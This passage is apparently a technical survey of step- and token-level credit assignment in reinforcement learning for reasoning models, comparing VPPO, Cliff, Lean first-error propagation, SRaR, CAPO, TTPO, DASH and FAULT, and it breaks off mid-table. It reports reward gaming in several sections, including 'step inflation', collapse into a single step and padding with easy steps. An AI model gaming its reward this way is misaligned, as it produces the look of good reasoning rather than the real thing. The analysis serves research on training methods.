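| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 37.1 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.0 | 44.8 |

Liu and colleagues report the better version for each model as their main result. They attribute the difference to the quality of the prefixes, which are good enough to protect fully when an instruction-tuned model writes them. But they choose between the versions using the same eight benchmarks on which they report the gains, which inflates the gains a little. Against GRPO without division, the fairer baseline, the mean-only version gains 1.4, 1.0 and 0.7 points, and the non-negative version gains 0.7, 0.2 and 1.5.

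For the 8B model, about three quarters of the 1.0-point gain comes from one small competition, HMMT February 2025, where the score rose from 6.7% to 12.9%. The gains are consistently positive, but Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

They also measured pass@k on AIME 2024 and 2025 to check whether the prefix reward preserves several ways of solving a problem. At 128 attempts per problem, VPPO solved more problems than GRPO with all three models: 53.4% against 49.9% with Qwen3-4B-Base, 59.9% against 53.3% with Qwen3-8B-Base, and 70.6% against 68.1% with the non-thinking Qwen3-4B. The two years have 60 problems in total, so these differences amount to between one and four problems. At 8 and 16 attempts, the non-thinking model did slightly worse with VPPO than with GRPO.

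### A theorem about rare correct solutions

Liu and colleagues support the prefix reward with a theorem about a simplified problem. A solution has H steps, the model chooses between two options at each step, and exactly one of the 2^H paths leads to the right answer. The model starts by choosing at random. To make it succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, the expected number of samples N satisfies

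$$\mathbb{E}[N_{\text{outcome}}] \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{2^H}{\eta H}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[N_{\text{prefix}}] \le O\!\left(\frac{H}{\eta\alpha}\log\frac{H}{\epsilon}\right)$$

where η is the learning rate. The symbols Ω and O hide constant factors.

With an outcome reward, the model learns nothing until it samples the whole correct path, which takes about a million attempts on average for 20 steps. A prefix reward gives some credit to the half of the first attempts that get the first step right, so the model soon learns that step, then the second, and so on.

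The exponential gap depends on assumptions that real training doesn't meet. The proof assumes that the first-error detector never makes a mistake, and that each point in the tree has its own probabilities, so learning at one point can't disturb another. Most importantly, it defines a correct step as a step towards the answer, whereas a real solution can contain valid steps that lead nowhere. It also assumes a random starting point, but a trained language model starts far from random. The proof doesn't subtract a mean from the rewards, so steps after the error get zero instead of a penalty. The theorem therefore supports rewarding the prefix, but it doesn't show whether penalising the remainder helps.

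### Step inflation

When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole correct prefix, the model began to split its work into more and more steps. Software recognises a step by the label "Step" and a number, and the PRM marks a whole step wrong if any part of it is wrong. Suppose a wrong response in the four-response example has two steps of 50 tokens each. The error after token 60 falls in the second step, so only the first 50 tokens earn the reward. If the model writes the same text in steps of 10 tokens, the first 60 tokens earn it.

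This splitting makes the boundary more accurate, so the extra reward is partly deserved, but it continues well past the point where it is useful. On a short algebra problem about two linear functions, a model trained this way used 26 numbered steps, some of which only described the next step. A model trained with the corrected method solved the same problem in four steps.

The correction is to leave the last c tokens of the correct prefix unrewarded. Liu and colleagues tried three values of c with Qwen3-4B-Base:

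| Rewarded part | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole correct prefix | 34.4 |
| All but the last 200 tokens | 34.9 |
| All but a tenth of the response's length | 34.5 |
| All but as many tokens as the prompt has | 35.4 |

Liu and colleagues used the prompt's length in their main experiments, and the number of steps then stayed roughly stable. Without shortening, VPPO beat GRPO without division by only 0.4 points on this model, so most of the 1.4-point gain depends on the shortening. They give no theoretical reason for using the prompt's length and acknowledge that it won't suit every case.

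The drawback of shortening is that it removes correct tokens from the reward. If the prompt in the four-response example has 20 tokens, each wrong response keeps 40 rewarded tokens and the group mean falls to 0.4. The rewarded tokens get +0.1, but the 20 correct tokens just before the error get −0.4, the same as the error itself.

The incentive to lengthen the prefix also remains. Once the prefix is longer than c, each further correct token still extends the rewarded part by one. But the newest splits, close to the error, now fall among the penalised tokens, which probably explains why the inflation subsided.

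The size of the reward, α, also matters. With α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.3% or 35.4%. At 0.9 its average fell to 33.0%, below GRPO's, because a good start followed by a wrong answer then earned almost as much reward as a right answer.

### Cliff's milder penalty

Cliff replaces the PRM with a general-purpose LLM judge, the teacher. The teacher compares each response with the teacher's own solution and identifies the first faulty sentence. If the teacher's solution fails the answer check, Cliff uses GRPO for the whole group instead.

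Let A_cor and A_inc be the ordinary GRPO advantages of right and wrong responses. Cliff assigns

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_{\text{cor}} - b & \text{in a right response} \\ \lambda A_{\text{cor}} - b & \text{before the first error of a wrong response} \\ A_{\text{inc}} - b & \text{from the first error onwards} \end{cases}$$

The offset b is the average of these values over all tokens in the group, and subtracting it makes the final advantages average zero. The parameter λ sets how strongly the method rewards correct prefixes, and Han and colleagues use λ = 0.

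In the four-response example, A_cor is 1.73 and A_inc is −0.58. The 100 tokens of the right response contribute +173, the 180 prefix tokens contribute nothing, and the 120 remaining tokens contribute −69. Dividing the sum by 400 tokens gives b = 0.26. The table compares the resulting advantages with those of the other methods.

| Method | Right response | Correct prefix | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
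| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GRPO without division | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| VPPO, α = 0.5, whole prefix rewarded | +0.53 | +0.03 | −0.48 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | +1.47 | −0.26 | −0.84 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | +1.08 | +0.22 | −1.23 |

With λ = 0, Cliff still penalises the prefix, at a little under half of GRPO's rate. Han and colleagues write in their abstract that the method gives the correct prefix positive advantages, which is wrong for this example and for the setting they recommend. Elsewhere they say more accurately that the prefix gets a relatively higher advantage, and they state that λ = 0 gives it an advantage of −b.

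The sign of b depends on length. For λ = 0, the definition simplifies to

$$b = \sigma\,\frac{L_{\text{cor}} - E}{\bar L}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, L_cor the average length of the right responses, E the average length of the remainders and L̄ the average length of all responses. The prefix gets a positive advantage only if the right responses are shorter than the faulty parts of the wrong ones. Han and colleagues report a typical b of about 0.05 in training, so in practice the prefix gets a slight penalty and Cliff behaves almost like a mask.

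They chose λ = 0 to avoid the kind of exploitation that Liu and colleagues encountered. If a correct prefix earns a positive advantage, the model can gain by making the prefix longer. For Qwen3-4B with the strongest teacher, the average mathematics score fell from 65.7% at λ = 0 to 64.7% at 0.5 and 64.0% at 1. The average response had about 1,500 tokens at λ = 0 and 0.5, and 1,959 at 1. Even λ = 0 gave longer responses than GRPO, which averaged 1,279 tokens. One reason is that the token that ends a wrong response is always in the remainder, where the penalty is heavier than under GRPO if b is positive.

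A teacher might find no mistake in a response that reasoned soundly but ran out of space, and Cliff would then leave nearly all of it unpenalised. Han and colleagues therefore count every response that reaches the length limit as faulty from its first token. They also skip groups in which the responses are all right or all wrong, so Cliff, unlike VPPO, gets no training signal from problems the model never solves.

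### Cliff's results in 12 settings

Han and colleagues trained two small models on mathematics and coding, each with three teachers, which makes 12 settings. They also ran a control in which the teacher only judged whether a response was correct and every token got the same advantage. Each teacher's column in the table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, for the control and then for Cliff.

| Model and subject | GRPO | Unnamed state-of-the-art teacher | Qwen3-32B teacher | Gemma3-27B teacher |
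|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 61.7 | 62.4 → 65.7 | 61.2 → 64.6 | 62.0 → 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 24.2 | 24.8 → 26.0 | 25.5 → 26.0 | 24.8 → 25.6 |
| Phi-4-mini, mathematics | 49.8 | 49.9 → 51.7 | 50.2 → 51.5 | 49.9 → 50.9 |
| Phi-4-mini, coding | 21.7 | 24.9 → 24.9 | 22.7 → 23.6 | 22.0 → 23.3 |

Cliff beat GRPO in all 12 settings, by 2.1 points on average (the headline figure of 7% is a relative gain). It beat the control in 11 of them. The exception was Phi-4-mini on coding with the strongest teacher, where the control scored 24.94 and Cliff 24.93. Han and colleagues nevertheless write that Cliff was best everywhere.

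The control separates the effect of the split from the effect of having a teacher. In mathematics, the control improved on GRPO by only 0.2 points on average and Cliff by 2.3, so almost all of the gain came from the split. In coding, the control gained 1.2 points and Cliff 1.9, so the teacher's verdict alone accounts for most of the improvement. One possible reason is that the ordinary reward requires a program to pass every test, while the teacher is instructed to excuse bugs that affect only rare inputs, so a nearly correct program could earn a reward.

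The split depends on a sound reference solution when the teacher is weak. Without the check on the teacher's answer, Phi-4-mini's mathematics score dropped to 49.7% with Qwen3-32B as teacher and 48.3% with Gemma3-27B, both below GRPO. With the strongest teacher, the score barely changed.

This supports confining the penalty better than the RULES experiments do, because the control keeps the teacher and removes only the boundary. It doesn't show how accurate the boundary must be. Neither Han and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a run with randomly placed boundaries, which would show this.

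### Lean proofs

Kim and Yun train models that write proofs directly in Lean, without any commentary in ordinary language. Lean's error reports set the boundary, and each tactic T in a proof gets a score:

$$\varphi(T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the whole proof is valid} \\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and } T \text{ comes before the first error} \\ -0.1 & \text{if the proof fails and } T \text{ is at or after the first error} \end{cases}$$

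Tactics after the first error get a score of −0.1 even if Lean reports no error in them. Kim and Yun call this first-error propagation. They subtract the group's share of successful proofs from each score and add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token usually names the tactic, such as "intro" or "apply", and so determines what kind of step follows.

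The scores suggest that sound tactics get off lightly, but the subtraction changes this. Kim and Yun sample four proofs per theorem, so the four-response example fits their set-up. With one valid proof out of four, the first token of a sound tactic in a failed proof gets −0.58 − 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.88. From the first error onwards, the first tokens get −0.93. Both values are worse than GRPO's −0.58, and they differ by only 0.05. The method therefore concentrates pressure on the choice of tactic much more than it distinguishes the prefix from the remainder. (A proof that takes Lean longer than 15 seconds to check gets tactic scores of zero, which is better than the score of a sound tactic in a failed proof.)

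Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 theorems and tested them on MiniF2F (competition problems) and ProofNet (university mathematics). The table gives the percentage of theorems proved at least once in 32 or 64 attempts.

| Model and training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, before training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
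| STP-Lean, GRPO | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| STP-Lean, full method | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| STP-Lean, no propagation | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| STP-Lean, −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, before training | 54.9 | 57.2 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, GRPO | 55.3 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, full method | 56.3 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

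The full method beat GRPO in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. The gains were at most 1.4 points, which is three or four theorems on MiniF2F, and the standard deviations were up to 1 point.

The version that gives every tactic −0.1 removes the boundary and changes nothing else. It did better than the full method on MiniF2F with 32 attempts, but 0.5 to 1.0 points worse on the other three measures. The position of the score within a tactic mattered about as much. STP-Lean's results were 0.5 to 1.4 points lower when Kim and Yun spread the score over all of a tactic's tokens than when they put it on the first token alone.

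They also describe a failure in which Lean's first error came too late to be useful. The model was working on a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad about all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. It substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation and then called "omega", a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which failed because the goal was a statement about an unknown function. The substitutions got the milder score because they were valid, even though the approach could not succeed.

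### Whether everything after the first error deserves blame

All three methods treat everything after the first error as a single block. Han and colleagues justify this by analogy with logic, where the statement "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Once a premise is wrong, they argue, judging what follows adds little information. They don't present the analogy as a proof, and it covers only the steps that rely on the error. A solution might miscount one case and then count a separate case correctly. A Lean proof of "A and B" can fail on A and still contain valid tactics for B, but first-error propagation marks those tactics as faulty.

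Kim and Yun's version without propagation is the only direct test of this assumption in the three studies. Removing propagation lowered STP-Lean's results by 0.7 to 1.2 points, so penalising the later tactics seems to have helped slightly. But Lean is the most favourable case for the assumption, because a Lean proof with an error fails whatever the model writes next, whereas a model reasoning in ordinary language can write "wait" and take the error back.

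Models vary greatly in how often they correct errors in their reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected them in 42.7% of cases on grade-school problems and 81.9% on harder ones. The DeepSeek-R1 models did so in fewer than 6% of the grade-school cases, but in 55% to 78% of those cases they reached the right answer without correcting the error in the text. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), however, reports that a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong answer.

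High recovery rates don't refute the assumption, because the methods split only wrong responses. When a model corrects an error, it often reaches the right answer, so wrong responses contain a disproportionate share of uncorrected errors. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines 484 errors by four models on problems from DAPO-MATH and classifies 89% as traps, in which the model builds on an early deviation and never recovers. The share was lowest, at 80%, for the largest model, gpt-oss-120B. Blaming everything after the first error therefore seems reasonable for most wrong responses.

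In the exceptions, splitting at the first error can penalise a lot of sound reasoning. Suppose a wrong response of 100 tokens contains a slip at token 20, corrects it at token 30, reasons soundly up to token 80 and then makes the error that leads to the wrong answer. A boundary at the first error penalises 81 tokens, including the correction and 50 tokens of sound work. A boundary at the first uncorrected error penalises about 20. The penalty may affect the correction most, since words such as "wait" are often less likely than routine algebra, and a penalty has a larger effect on unlikely tokens.

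Better instructions for the judge avoid much of this. Han and colleagues tell the teacher never to flag a failed attempt that the response later corrects, so Cliff looks for the first uncorrected error. *InT* (2026) similarly counts an error as critical only if it invalidates the current line of reasoning and nothing later corrects or disputes it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes representing a solution as a graph and judging only the derivation that remains after the model withdraws its mistakes.

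VPPO has no such instruction, because a PRM only returns scores. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested the PRM that VPPO uses on solutions with right answers. It accepted 98% of those without errors but only 88% of those in which the model had corrected itself. The acceptance rates of two other PRMs fell much further, from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. Liu and colleagues trained models that write fairly short, numbered solutions, where corrections are probably rare, but the problem would be larger for models that reason at length.

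Yang and colleagues instead label every step after an error. A step is wrong if it builds on the error, and correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. An LLM judge applied these rules to 1.7 million training examples. On a test of single steps, the resulting PRM had an F1 of 82.8%, compared with 76.8% for the PRM in VPPO. Yang and colleagues used their PRM to choose between finished solutions and to guide a search, so they didn't test whether training improves when later correct steps aren't penalised.

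Even finer labels can penalise a step that helps correct a mistake. *My FAULT* (2026) describes an agent that had to heat a tomato in a simulated kitchen. It tried three times to heat the tomato at the wrong moment, wrongly assumed it was hot, examined it and found it cold, and then finished the task. The method assigned 89% of its penalty to the three useless attempts, but also about 10% to the examination that revealed the mistake.

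*Reflective Recovery* (2026) reverses the usual division by training the model only on tokens after the error. It keeps the erroneous beginning as context, masks it out of the loss, and trains on a newly sampled continuation that reaches the right answer.

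## Separate rewards for single steps and tokens

Splitting a response at its first error also penalises the valid steps that come later. Scoring every step or token separately can avoid this. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applied an early version of this idea to long written answers, training a separate reward model for each type of error. One scored short passages for irrelevance and repetition, another scored sentences for false statements, and a third scored the whole answer for missing information. The reward for a false sentence came at the end of that sentence instead of at the end of the answer.

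### A rubric for each problem

The researchers who found that half the steps in wrong responses were correct, Xie, Zhao and colleagues, call their method Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR). A rubric here is a list of things to look for in solutions to one particular problem. To write the rubrics, GPT-5 solved each of about 16,500 problems several times and then compared its right solutions with its wrong ones. The items are of three types:

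- A "suggest" item names a step that a standard solution needs, and earns a reward.
- A "pitfall" item names a likely mistake, and costs a penalty.
- A "bonus" item names an optional insight or shortcut, and earns a reward.

In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy), which is 10. The suggest items are to multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and isolate xy + 1/(xy). The pitfall is leaving out the 2, and the bonus is for never solving for x or y separately.

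In training, the model writes numbered steps. The open model gpt-oss-20B acts as the judge and decides, for each item, whether the response meets it and which step it belongs to. The suggest items share a total reward of 0.8, the pitfalls a total of −1 and the bonuses a total of 1. The score d of a step is the sum of its items, and each token in step k of response i gets the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

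The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage, with a small part of r reserved for correct formatting. In the second term, μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for step k across the group.

Suppose the responses in the four-response example each have three steps, which end at tokens 60, 80 and 100. The rubric has four suggest items worth 0.2 each and one pitfall worth −1. All four responses meet two suggest items in step 1. In step 2, the right response meets a third item and the wrong ones fall into the pitfall. In step 3, the right response and one of the wrong ones, B, meet the last item, but C and D do not. The advantages are:

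| Step | Right response | B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +3.46 | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| 3 | +2.73 | +0.42 | −1.58 |

The last step of B gets a reward even though it follows an error. But the correct opening of each wrong response still gets −0.58, the same as under GRPO, because a step that every response does equally well has a rubric term of zero. Dividing by σ_k also removes the difference in size between the items. C loses more for missing an item worth 0.2 than for a mistake worth 1.

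Xie, Zhao and colleagues go too far in claiming that, because the rubric scores never enter the outcome baseline, no response can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. If B had missed the last item, its final step would have had an advantage of −1.15 instead of +0.42. In a group of eight, the only response to meet an item can gain as much as 2.65 on that step.

### Whether equal step numbers are comparable

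The normalisation compares step 3 of one response with step 3 of the others, even if they contain different parts of the solution. In the problem above, each suggest item is worth about 0.27. Suppose half the responses multiply the equations in step 1, then expand and isolate the expression in step 2, while the other half multiply and expand in step 1 and isolate the expression in step 2. Although the mathematics is identical, the first group gets −1 for step 1 and +1 for step 2, and the second group gets the reverse.

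A response that puts all three items into step 1 would score highest on that step and have no later steps on which to lose the gain. Xie, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pack several operations into one step, but they expect this only to make the reward coarser. The example suggests that it can also make the reward larger. When they removed the normalisation, the model collapsed into writing a single step, which in one case ran to over 4,000 tokens, and its average score fell from 72.5% to 56.8%. With the normalisation, the gain disappears once all responses use the same layout, which may be why the full method remained stable.

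Comparing scores item by item would avoid the mismatch, since the same rubric applies to every response to a problem. The mismatch may also be limited in practice because the responses have few steps, on average 3.6 for AIME 2025 and 1.6 for the Minerva benchmark, but this also makes each step a large part of the response.

### Results for SRaR

The main baseline is Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), which combines the same items into one score for the whole response. DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, uses no rubric. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks for two models in non-thinking mode.

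| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| DAPO | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| RaR | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SRaR | 72.5 | 75.8 |

RaR and SRaR use the same judge, problems and rubrics, so the difference in their results is good evidence for scoring steps separately. A variant that merges the outcome and rubric scores before assigning them to steps still reached 72.1% with the smaller model, so keeping the two advantages separate adds little. For the larger model, about 85% of the gain over RaR comes from Minerva and OlympiadBench, where the model had one attempt per problem. The other four benchmarks improved by less than a point each. In programming, SRaR beat RaR on all four benchmarks but clearly beat DAPO on only one.

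Each item type also worked alone. With only suggest, pitfall or bonus items, SRaR averaged 71.4%, 72.0% and 70.9% respectively, between 2.9 and 4.3 points above RaR with the same items. The result for bonus items is puzzling because about a third of the problems have none, and in a sample of 100 training responses, correct responses met only 12.5% of the bonus items and incorrect ones met none. Such a sparse signal seems unlikely to identify many good steps, so some of the gain may have another cause, such as the large advantage that normalisation gives to a rare success.

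Xie, Zhao and colleagues also measured the Faithful Reasoning Rate, the share of responses with a right answer and no step that a judge marks wrong. On AIME 2025, it rose from 34.5% with RaR (10 of 29 responses) to 46.7% with SRaR (14 of 30), a difference of about one standard error. None of the 14 right answers from SRaR had a step marked wrong, compared with 2 of the 12 from RaR.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues measured repetition in 960 responses per model. They counted a response as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted at step 1, repeated a step heading or duplicated more than a tenth of its paragraphs. RaR looped in 48.1% of responses and SRaR in 26.5%. Among the responses that didn't loop, the two were about equally accurate (53.4% and 52.8%), so SRaR's advantage came from looping less often and from being more accurate when it did loop. The untrained model looped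 in 56.8% of responses but used only 0.9 self-correction phrases on average, compared with 14.8 for SRaR. The paper doesn't give a looping rate for DAPO, so it is unclear whether SRaR loops less than a model trained only on outcomes.

### How reliable the rubric judge is

Two of the researchers checked the judge on 664 items from 100 training responses. They agreed with the judge 89.3% of the time on whether a response met an item. When the researchers and the judge both picked out a specific step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time, so about a fifth of these rewards and penalties go to a different step from the one a person would choose. When the judge assessed the same response again, its verdict changed on fewer than 2% of items, so judging each response several times would not remove these errors.

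The method still beat RaR's average of 69.0% when trained with weaker judges, averaging 70.9% with Qwen3-30B-A3B and 71.0% with the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Oddly, the smaller judge did no worse, perhaps because the judge's accuracy matters little within this range or because training runs vary by a point or two.

### A judge that lists the wrong steps

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, do without a rubric (their first author is a different Xie). Software splits the response into steps at blank lines, and a judge with at least 70 billion parameters lists the numbers of all the wrong ones in a single pass. Each token then gets the reward

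$$R_t = W_{\text{whole}}\, r - W_{\text{process}}\, \mathbb{1}[t \text{ is in a wrong step}]$$

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the indicator is 1 for tokens in a wrong step and 0 elsewhere. The weights are 2 for the outcome and 1 for the process, so a wrong step in a response with the right answer gets a higher reward than a correct step in a response with the wrong answer. Each token's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of all tokens in the group, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

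Under its instructions, the judge should not mark a step wrong just because it builds on an earlier false result. Suppose that, in each wrong response of the four-response example, tokens 61 to 80 contain the error and the last 20 tokens follow validly from it. The mean reward is 0.35 and the standard deviation 1.01. The right response gets an advantage of +1.63, the wrong steps get −1.33, and all other tokens in the wrong responses get −0.35, whether they come before or after the error. These valid steps are still penalised, at about 60% of GRPO's −0.58. If all four responses are wrong and have errors of the same length, the unmarked tokens get +0.5 and the wrong steps −2.0.

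The reward formula also covers right answers with flawed reasoning, but the judge may miss many of them because the prompt requires it to identify wrong steps only if it has first decided that the whole solution is incorrect.

To reduce noise, Xie, Shi and colleagues have the judge assess each response four times and then combine the verdicts. Suppose each assessment flags a wrong step with probability 70% and a correct step with probability 10%, independently of the others. The voting rules would then give:

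| A step counts as wrong if flagged by | Wrong steps penalised | Correct steps penalised |
|---|---|---|
| All four assessments | 24% | 0.01% |
| At least two | 92% | 5% |
| At least one | 99% | 34% |

In practice, assessments by the same judge tend to contain the same mistakes, so voting helps less than this. The table below gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the mathematics benchmarks. In the second column of results, the same kind of judge assesses only the response as a whole.

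| Model | GRPO | GRPO with judge | CAPO, one assessment | CAPO, all four | CAPO, at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 13.4 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3-3B | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.8 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

With voting, CAPO beat both baselines on every model. The judge made little difference when it assessed only whole responses, so marking single steps seems to have helped. But GRPO is a weak baseline here, because it left the Qwen models slightly below the 29.9% and 31.3% they scored before reinforcement learning. One possible reason is the learning rate, which for the 7B model was a fiftieth of the one in the SRaR experiments. Half of the 7B model's gain from CAPO comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

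Unanimity worked best for the two smallest models. Xie, Shi and colleagues think this is because weaker models need stricter correction. But by their definition, unanimity penalises the fewest steps, so the smallest models did best with the mildest correction.

The weight of the process penalty matters too. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average over three mathematics benchmarks was 30.2% for a weight of 1, 29.5% for 2 and 26.2% for 5. At the highest weight, the model learned to write long series of easy, correct steps while its answers got worse. Giving the judge a reference solution made almost no difference. The 7B model averaged 38.0% over all benchmarks with one and 37.9% without.

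### A mask based on the model's own probabilities

*TTPO* describes a method that selects single tokens without any judge. It trains on problems with no known answers and treats the most common answer among 64 responses as correct. On responses with that answer, the model learns to imitate a teacher, which is the original model in thinking mode with the answer in its prompt. All other responses get a penalty, and a mask restricts it to half of their tokens. For a token with probability p, the selection score is

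$$s_t = -\log p_t \,(1 - \hat H_t)$$

where Ĥ is the entropy at that position, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the response. The mask keeps tokens whose score is at or above the response's median. Some invented cases show how the score behaves:

| Token | Probability | Ĥ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely, where the model strongly favoured another token | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.40 |
| Unlikely, where many tokens were plausible | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
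| False claim of which the model was sure | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Routine arithmetic | 0.999 | 0.0 | 0.001 |

The paper describes the tokens that are still penalised as confident errors. In its worked example, a response to a geometry problem treats side CD of a square as vertical, although the response's own coordinates make it horizontal. The mask keeps the penalty on "which is vertical" and removes it from correct fragments such as "= 6".

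The score, however, contains no information about whether a token is correct. It is highest when the model was confident in one token and the sampling drew another, which may be a slip or just an unusual choice of words. A false claim that the model firmly believes scores low. The rule rests on an earlier finding, which the paper takes from a method called STAPO, that tokens with low probability and low entropy are anomalous. STAPO uses it in right responses, where it removes the reward from such tokens. (A few passages of *TTPO* say that its mask removes these tokens too, but the formula and the example keep them.)

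The mask may also have less effect than it appears to. If 60% of a response's tokens have a probability above 0.99, the median score is below about 0.01, so the mask removes only tokens with very low scores, mostly ones to which the model gave a probability near 1. The factor 1 − p already makes the penalty on those tokens tiny, and most tokens with several plausible alternatives are still penalised. Training also uses only the first 1,024 tokens of each response, so later errors get no penalty.

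Without the mask, Qwen3-1.7B's scores fell from 46.5% to 45.4% on AIME 2026, from 31.6% to 29.5% on HMMT 2026 and from 54.7% to 50.0% on BRUMO 2025, another competition. The BRUMO drop may overstate the mask's effect, because the full method's 54.7% may be partly luck. All eleven changes to the method that the paper tests on these benchmarks lowered the BRUMO score by 1.9 to 4.7 points, including one that merely chose the training responses at random.

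The penalties also depend on the majority vote. On AIME 2026, the most common answer was wrong for about 85% of problems. On those problems, about 79% of the responses that disagreed with it were also wrong, so roughly a fifth of the penalised responses had the right answer.

### Weights based on a token's influence

Any scheme that weights tokens unequally could help or harm training for reasons unrelated to which tokens it favours. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with random token weights. The paper's method replaces each token in turn with a blank and measures how much the model's probabilities for its final answer change. Tokens with more influence get a larger share of the advantage, while the total stays the same. A faster version estimates the influence of all tokens at once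 from gradients.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the average benchmark score was 51.3% with GRPO, 51.1% with random weights, 52.5% with weights based on entropy and 53.7% with weights based on influence. The fast version reached 53.2%. Unequal weights therefore help only when they are chosen well.

However, a token can strongly influence the answer without being wrong. In the earlier problem about x + 4/x, the lower bound of 4 is correct and only the final answer of 4 is wrong. Blanking out the 4 in the bound would probably change the answer considerably, so this correct token would get a heavier penalty than under GRPO.

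### Answers along the way

A model often states an answer and then continues its response. DASH, the method in *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026), cuts the response at each stated answer and labels each segment automatically by comparing its answer with the known one. A segment that ends in a right answer gets a positive advantage. One that ends in a wrong answer gets a negative advantage that grows towards the end of the segment.

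Suppose a model answers 4, corrects this to 13/3 and then wrongly changes its answer back to 4. DASH rewards the correction and penalises only the change back. It gives the reasoning before the first answer a weak reward, because the response reached the right answer at some point. If the response had never reached the right answer, that reasoning would get no update.

The labels take almost no extra work to produce, but they show only that a segment ended badly, not which of its steps was wrong. On four mathematics benchmarks, adding DASH to GRPO raised the average of a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 57.0% to 57.5%, and adding it to a variant called Dr. GRPO raised it from 58.1% to 59.5%. For two other models, the gains over GRPO were 1.5 and 4.1 points. The method also gives partial credit to responses that found the right answer and then abandoned it. Without this credit, the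 Nemotron average fell to 54.6%, so the gain isn't due to the segment advantages alone.

### An agent that diagnoses its own runs

*My FAULT* has an agent read its own finished run, knowing the outcome, and list its errors. Each entry gives a type of error, a step number and an exact quotation from that step. Software discards entries whose quotation doesn't match the step. This check confirms that the quoted text exists but doesn't test whether it is a mistake.

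The method then estimates a price for each type of error. It compares runs of the same task and fits a regression that predicts which of them succeeded from how often each error occurred. Errors that go with failure get a price w between 0 and 1, and the others cost nothing. For a run of T steps with n_k errors of type k, the total penalty is

$$P = \lambda \,\min\!\left(1, \sum_k w_k \frac{n_k}{T}\right)$$

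Each faulty step gets a share of P in proportion to the weights of its errors. For example, suppose a run of ten steps has two errors with weight 1 and one with weight 0.5, all in different steps. The weights add up to 2.5, which is 0.25 when divided by the number of steps. With λ = 0.4, P is 0.1, and the three faulty steps get 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02.

These amounts are added to the outcome reward. If success earns 1 and half the runs of a task succeed, every step of a failed run is already about 0.5 below the average, and the two worst steps are about 0.54 below it, so the fault labels make little difference. They matter when all runs fail. If every run looks like the one above, the unmarked steps get about +0.01 and the two worst steps −0.03, whereas GRPO would give no signal. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, all runs had the same outcome in about 60% of the training groups.

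To test where the penalties fall, an independent LLM judge marked the decisive error in 300 failed runs, defined as the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. FAULT gave its largest penalty to that step in 82 runs (27%), compared with 21 (7%) for GiGPO, an earlier method that compares steps taken from the same situation in different runs. GRPO has no most penalised step, and the paper describes it only as close to random. A random choice among 30 steps, the length of a failed run, would match the judge's in about 10 runs. FAULT does much better than that, but its largest penalty still fell on a different step in nearly three quarters of the runs.

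The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and the last column covers questions that the agent answers by searching. Like FAULT, the diagnosis-trained versions start from a model already trained to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's error diagnoses.

| Training | ALFWorld, success (%) | WebShop, score | Search questions (%) |
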